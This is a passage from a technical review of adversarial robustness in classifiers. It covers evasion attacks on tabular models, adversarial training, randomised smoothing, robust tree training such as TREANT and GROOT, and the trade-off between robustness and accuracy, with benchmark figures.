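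The random forest's lead over XGBoost on credit data is misleading. The forest kept 27.5% accuracy under direct attack, but only 6.5% when Djilani and colleagues tried samples crafted against VIME, another neural network, so the direct attack's search had missed many adversarial samples. XGBoost kept 10.2% against the same samples, which makes it slightly more robust than the forest. The gradient attack alone also overstated TabICL's robustness on phishing data, where the model kept 82.9% accuracy under that attack but 20.2% once the search followed.

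An exact integer program can include many rules of this kind and would give a firmer answer for the trees.

The table doesn't show how much the rules hinder an attacker. Measuring that would require running the same attack with and without them. Some indirect evidence suggests they can hinder one, since Zaro's traffic detectors and the random forests tested on Android malware both resisted attacks that could change only some features.

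In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN scored higher than XGBoost on average in all nine conditions tested. But TabPFN already led by 0.026 without an attack, and its lead in the other conditions ranged from 0.014 to 0.046. Several conditions also involve poisoning or transformed features instead of evasion, so the result provides little evidence about adversarial samples.

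### Do real attackers use these methods?

Biggio and colleagues note that spammers have long evaded filters by disguising suspicious words and adding words common in legitimate mail. This is evasion as defined here, but spammers can do it by trial and error, without computing a gradient or training a surrogate model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* argues that image recognition has few real adversaries, but that computer security has adversaries with clear motives, such as ransomware developers who get paid only if their software goes undetected. It also cites a 2019 demonstration by security researchers against Cylance, a commercial anti-malware product that uses machine learning. The demonstration shows that a deployed product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were using the method.

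## What makes each kind of model harder to fool, and at what cost?

The most reliable way to harden a model is to train it for the worst input an attacker could make from each training example. A formula gives that worst case for a linear SVM, and a tree-building program can work it out one split at a time. A neural network needs a fresh attack on every image throughout training. Even so, the best network on the standard CIFAR-10 ranking fails on about a quarter of test images when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

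### Adversarial training of neural networks

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises over θ

the average of max L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), where the maximum is over all δ within the budget.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and ordinary training goes on around it:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
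2. Attack each image with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), holding the weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it, holding the images fixed.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Adversarial training has to repeat the attack at every update because samples crafted against the old weights may not fool the new ones. With seven PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) reduces the attack to a single FGSM step from a random starting point, though the resulting model is slightly less robust than one trained with PGD.

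RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows how much the method has improved since, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 throughout. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth in layers and the second is its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
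|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks in the three middle rows share the same design, so their gains come from training, and much of that gain seems to be due to the data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and image generators produced the rest. The 2023 network used fewer synthetic images than the 2021 one, but they came from a better generator.

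The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which has about 365 million weights, still led the ranking in April 2026. A rival, MeanSparse, adds a step to that network that suppresses small variations in its features. The modified network's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that replaces the added step with a smooth approximation reduced it to 73.10%, below the original network's figure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the AutoAttack figure alone.

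#### How far can scaling go?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network and the amount and quality of its data. They found that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. By balancing network size and data better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images.

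The same curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer match their labels. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault of the test, since a model marked wrong on such an image may have given the right answer.

Reaching even that level by scale alone looks impractical. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, say that training the largest such models takes over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Two papers have since reported more than 73.71%, both based on their authors' own tests.

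*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. After very long training with 50 million synthetic images, the model correctly classified 74.97% of images under AutoAttack and 95.76% of unaltered images.

Habibi and colleagues trained their network without adversarial samples. It replaces ordinary units with coupled oscillators that pull their neighbours towards a consistent state, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Its accuracy was 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for models with random behaviour, but only 70.59% on samples crafted against an ordinary ResNet-50. AutoAttack had full access to the model, so it should have done more damage than those samples. Habibi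 and colleagues accept that 76.63% is not a worst-case figure. Square Attack did less damage than AutoAttack, which is evidence against severe gradient masking, but an attack designed for the oscillators might still lower accuracy much further.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training does not prove that the finished network is robust, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation. Randomised smoothing does provide a proof, and it works for any classifier, including an SVM or a tree ensemble, because it uses only the classifier's predicted labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

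The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability of at least p₁ and every other label has a probability of at most p₂. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

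The formula comes from the case of a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the input must be 1.28σ from the boundary. An attacker who moves the input that distance straight towards the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, and any further move changes the majority. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for the same 90%, no other shape of boundary lets the attacker succeed with a smaller move.

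Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct labels for 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5.

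The guarantee is much weaker for L∞. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 colour values has an L2 length of 1.74, well beyond the 0.95 in the example. Other defences train a network so that a verifier can prove its L∞ robustness directly. RobustBench lists one such network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

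### Why regularising an SVM is robust training

An SVM's training program penalises each example by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y*g(*x*)), where *y* is +1 or −1. The product *y*g(*x*) is positive if the label is correct. An L2 perturbation of length ε can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₂ in a linear SVM, so the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − *y*g(*x*) + ε‖w‖₂).

For an L∞ budget, ‖w‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₂. Accounting for the worst-case perturbation in a linear SVM takes one subtraction from the margin, whereas a neural network needs several gradient computations per image to search for that perturbation.

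The tilted boundary from the earlier discussion of causes shows the effect of training on the worst-case loss. The two classes lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both give them scores of −1 and 1, so both have an ordinary hinge loss of zero. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case margin is 0.9 for the first set of weights but about −0.005 for the second, whose length is 10.05. Training on the worst-case loss therefore avoids the second set, which produces the tilted boundary.

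Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved the general connection in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009). Their attacker has one budget c to divide among all the training examples. If no boundary separates the data perfectly, the largest total hinge loss the attacker can cause is exactly

the ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖₂.

Training a linear SVM against L2 changes adds a penalty on ‖w‖₂, the size of the weights, which is a form of regularisation. The usual SVM penalises the square of ‖w‖₂ instead, but varying the strength of either penalty produces the same set of classifiers. An ordinary linear SVM is therefore already trained against L2 changes, with no extra work. For L∞ changes, the matching penalty is ‖w‖₁.

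The penalty's strength matters as well as its norm. Kantchelian and colleagues reported that their L1-penalised linear model was the more brittle of their two, and they made no exception for L∞ perturbations, against which the L1 penalty should in theory do better. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because they tuned both penalties for accuracy rather than for a perturbation budget.

For a kernel SVM, the guarantee applies in a hidden feature space in which the kernel acts as a dot product. With the RBF kernel, a perturbation δ moves the input in that space by

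√(2 − 2 exp(−γ‖δ‖²)), which is at most √(2γ) × ‖δ‖.

The limit is 0.28‖δ‖ at γ = 0.04 and ‖δ‖ at γ = 0.5. For the same score and weight norm, the narrower kernel (γ = 0.5) has a guaranteed distance about 3.5 times smaller. Regularisation is therefore no reason to trust the apparent robustness of narrow kernels, which Han and Rubinstein's quotient attack overcame.

### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues applied adversarial training to boosted trees that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. Before adding each tree, they used symbolic prediction to craft one adversarial sample against the current ensemble from each of the 11,876 training images. Each sample could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels, which they judged too few to turn a 2 into a 6. They then trained the next tree on the original images and these samples, with the samples correctly labeled.

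After 1,000 rounds, the ensemble had been trained on more than 11 million adversarial samples, but on no more than 24,000 images at a time. The trees had to be six levels deep instead of four to reach an acceptable error rate. With these deeper trees, the test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original ensemble, a difference of one image in 1,990.

The hardened ensemble withstood L0 attacks better than any other model in the study, including the SVM that had seemed the hardest to fool. But it was significantly easier to fool than the original trees under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks.

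The distances for the original trees are exact, but those for the hardened trees are upper bounds because the solver could not finish. A longer search could only lower these bounds, so the losses under L1, L2 and L∞ are certain, while the gain under L0 may be overstated.

A linear score shows how such a reversal can happen. If one pixel has a weight of 10 and the others have none, switching that pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves the score by 10, and changing every pixel by 0.1 moves it by 1. If all 784 pixels have a weight of 0.05, switching one pixel moves the score by only 0.05, but changing every pixel by 0.1 moves it by 3.92. Spreading the decision over more pixels makes the model harder to fool by changing a few pixels but easier to fool by changing many pixels slightly. Something similar may have happened in the trees, though Kantchelian and colleagues did not test for it.

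Neural networks hardened against one kind of change can also remain vulnerable to another. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist L∞ changes, but L2 changes still fooled it. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. RobustBench ranks models separately for the two norms.

### Choosing splits for their worst case

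Adversarial boosting still chooses thresholds in the ordinary way and relies on the added samples to improve them. A more direct approach is to judge each possible split by the damage an attacker could do to it.

Suppose a tree has to separate ten examples, five of class A and five of class B. On feature x₁, every A has the value 0.48 and every B has 0.52, so a threshold at 0.5 makes no errors. On x₂, every B and one A have the value 0.8, and the other As have 0.2, so a threshold at 0.5 makes one error. Ordinary training chooses x₁. But an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.05 can push all ten examples across that threshold and none across the threshold on x₂, so robust training chooses x₂.

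*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced this kind of training. If *k* examples lie close enough to a threshold to cross it, the attacker can arrange them in 2ᵏ ways, too many to check for every split. The method therefore takes the worst of only four arrangements: leave the examples alone, send them all left, send them all right, or swap each one to the opposite side.

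Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, object that the real worst case may not be among the four. Their own method avoids listing arrangements by giving each such example whichever branch hurts more. If the two new leaves predict *a* and *b*, the loss to minimise is

Σ ℓ(*a*, *y*) over examples that always go left + Σ ℓ(*b*, *y*) over examples that always go right + Σ max(ℓ(*a*, *y*), ℓ(*b*, *y*)) over examples that could go either way.

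For common losses this sum is convex, so a standard optimiser finds the best *a* and *b* quickly.

One worked example uses squared error as the loss and has seven training points, with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can send only the third point, with target 0, to either side of the first split. Ordinary training sets the leaves to −1 and 2, which gives a loss of 2 without an attack and 5 with one. Leaves of −1.5 and 1.6 reduce the loss under attack to 3.7.

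Growing the tree further can undo this. Splitting the right leaf into leaves of 1 and 2 would lower the loss if the third point stayed on the right, where its error would be 1. But the attacker can leave it on the left, where its squared error is 2.25, and the total loss rises to 3.75. TREANT therefore adds a constraint, called attack invariance, to each new split so that the attacker's earlier choice remains a best one. Here, the constraint changes the leaf of 1 to 1.5, and the loss under attack falls to 3.

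Calzavara and colleagues tested forests of such trees on three tabular datasets. The attacker followed rules suited to each dataset, such as raising a customer's recorded credit limit by up to 20,000 Taiwan dollars, and each change used up part of a budget. The table gives the area under the ROC curve at the largest budget. This area is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

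| Data | Adversarial boosting | Four-case robust splits | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

At the smallest budgets, TREANT and adversarial boosting performed almost equally well. The comparison may favour TREANT, since its inventors built it for attackers who follow such rules, whereas the four-case method was designed for L∞ changes. But Calzavara and colleagues strengthened adversarial boosting by replacing its greedy attack with an exhaustive one. TREANT lost a little performance on unaltered data.

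None of these methods certifies the finished ensemble, but *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) gives one that does. With one-split trees, the exact worst case under an L∞ budget is quick to compute, so the method adds whichever tree lowers the worst-case loss most. With deeper trees, it sums each tree's own worst output, even if no single input could produce them all. This sum may overstate the damage but can't understate it, so a model that passes this test is certain to be robust within the budget.

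Their boosted trees had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 87.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 76.8% on FashionMNIST at ε = 0.1, but only 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 result is lower than even the 32.24% for the verifiable network on RobustBench, so robust training doesn't make trees a good choice for photographs.

Vos and Verwer report that GROOT, their 2021 method for training robust trees, is about a hundred times faster than the best earlier method, with similar accuracy under attack. GROOT scores a split by its worst-case Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are in each branch. The attacker does most harm by giving both branches the same mix of classes, because the split then doesn't help predict the label. GROOT uses a formula to find how close the attacker can get to this, so it needs no numerical optimisation. Users can also set a separate limit on how much the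 attacker can change each feature.

### Must a robust model be less accurate?

For some data, a classifier can't be both robust and as accurate as possible on ordinary inputs. In the two-feature example from the section on causes, dropping the fragile feature made the classifier far more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by about 15 points. No training method can avoid that loss, since the full accuracy depends on the fragile feature.

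Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that images from different classes in CIFAR-10 and similar sets are more than twice as far apart as the largest change an attacker is usually allowed to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists, but known methods may not be able to learn it from the training data.

In practice, hardened networks are less accurate. Bunzel compared the 186 hardened models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. For 90 of them, he had the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

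| Task and budget | Exact matches | Average loss against the same design | Average loss against the best ordinary model, all hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

It is fairer to compare a hardened network with an ordinary one of the same design than with the best ordinary models, which often have much stronger designs. Only one of the 90 hardened networks was more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, by 0.39 points.

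These averages include networks dating back to 2018, and recent ones lose less accuracy. The averages also depend on which ordinary accuracy is used as the baseline. Bunzel uses 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10, but the ordinary network of that design on RobustBench scores 94.78%. A hardened version from 2023 scores 92.44%, so it loses 3.6 points by the first baseline and 2.3 by the second. The hardened network was trained on 20 million synthetic images that neither baseline network had. An ordinary network trained on those images might score higher than both baselines, which would make the true loss larger.

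Wu and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that accuracy on clean images and accuracy on adversarial images can rise together. Their smaller transformer is ViT-B/2, and their larger one is ViT-L/2.

| Network | Training epochs | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
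| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training data had a larger effect. Trained only on real images, the smaller network scored 77.16% without an attack and 56.85% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, it scored 94.40% and 73.77%.

With the data and network fixed, robustness again trades off against accuracy on unaltered images. Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty of β times the difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. Raising β from 2 to 6 reduced accuracy without an attack from 95.21% to 93.07%. Accuracy under attack peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and then fell.

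Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that the trade-off is partly built into a network's last layer. The usual layer scores each class by a dot product. Wang shows that a small change in the features tends to change this score by a larger percentage than it changes the distance to a class's centre, and concludes that the dot product separates classes better but is easier to attack. However, the label depends on which class scores highest, not on the percentage change in any one score. Choosing the nearest centre also means choosing the highest dot product plus an offset, because the nearest centre *c* to the features z is the one with the largest z·*c* − ‖*c*‖²/2. Both layers therefore draw flat boundaries between classes, and any difference in robustness must come from the features learned or from how well the attack works.

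In Habibi and colleagues' network, enlarging each oscillator from two dimensions to four raised accuracy without an attack from 86.81% to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03%. Running the two-dimensional oscillators for five steps instead of three lowered accuracy without an attack to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%.

Across the image results, the accuracy that models lose in becoming robust appears to shrink with better data and more computation. The best transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, 95.76%, is still 3.7 points below that of the best ordinary model.

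A defender can also recover some accuracy on unaltered images by combining two networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a hardened network, reaches 95.19% accuracy without an attack and 69.71% under the strongest attack tried. A single hardened WideResNet-70-16, trained with the same number of synthetic images, reaches 93.25% and 70.69%. The mixture is about two points more accurate on unaltered images and one point less accurate under attack, but the defender has to run both networks on every image.
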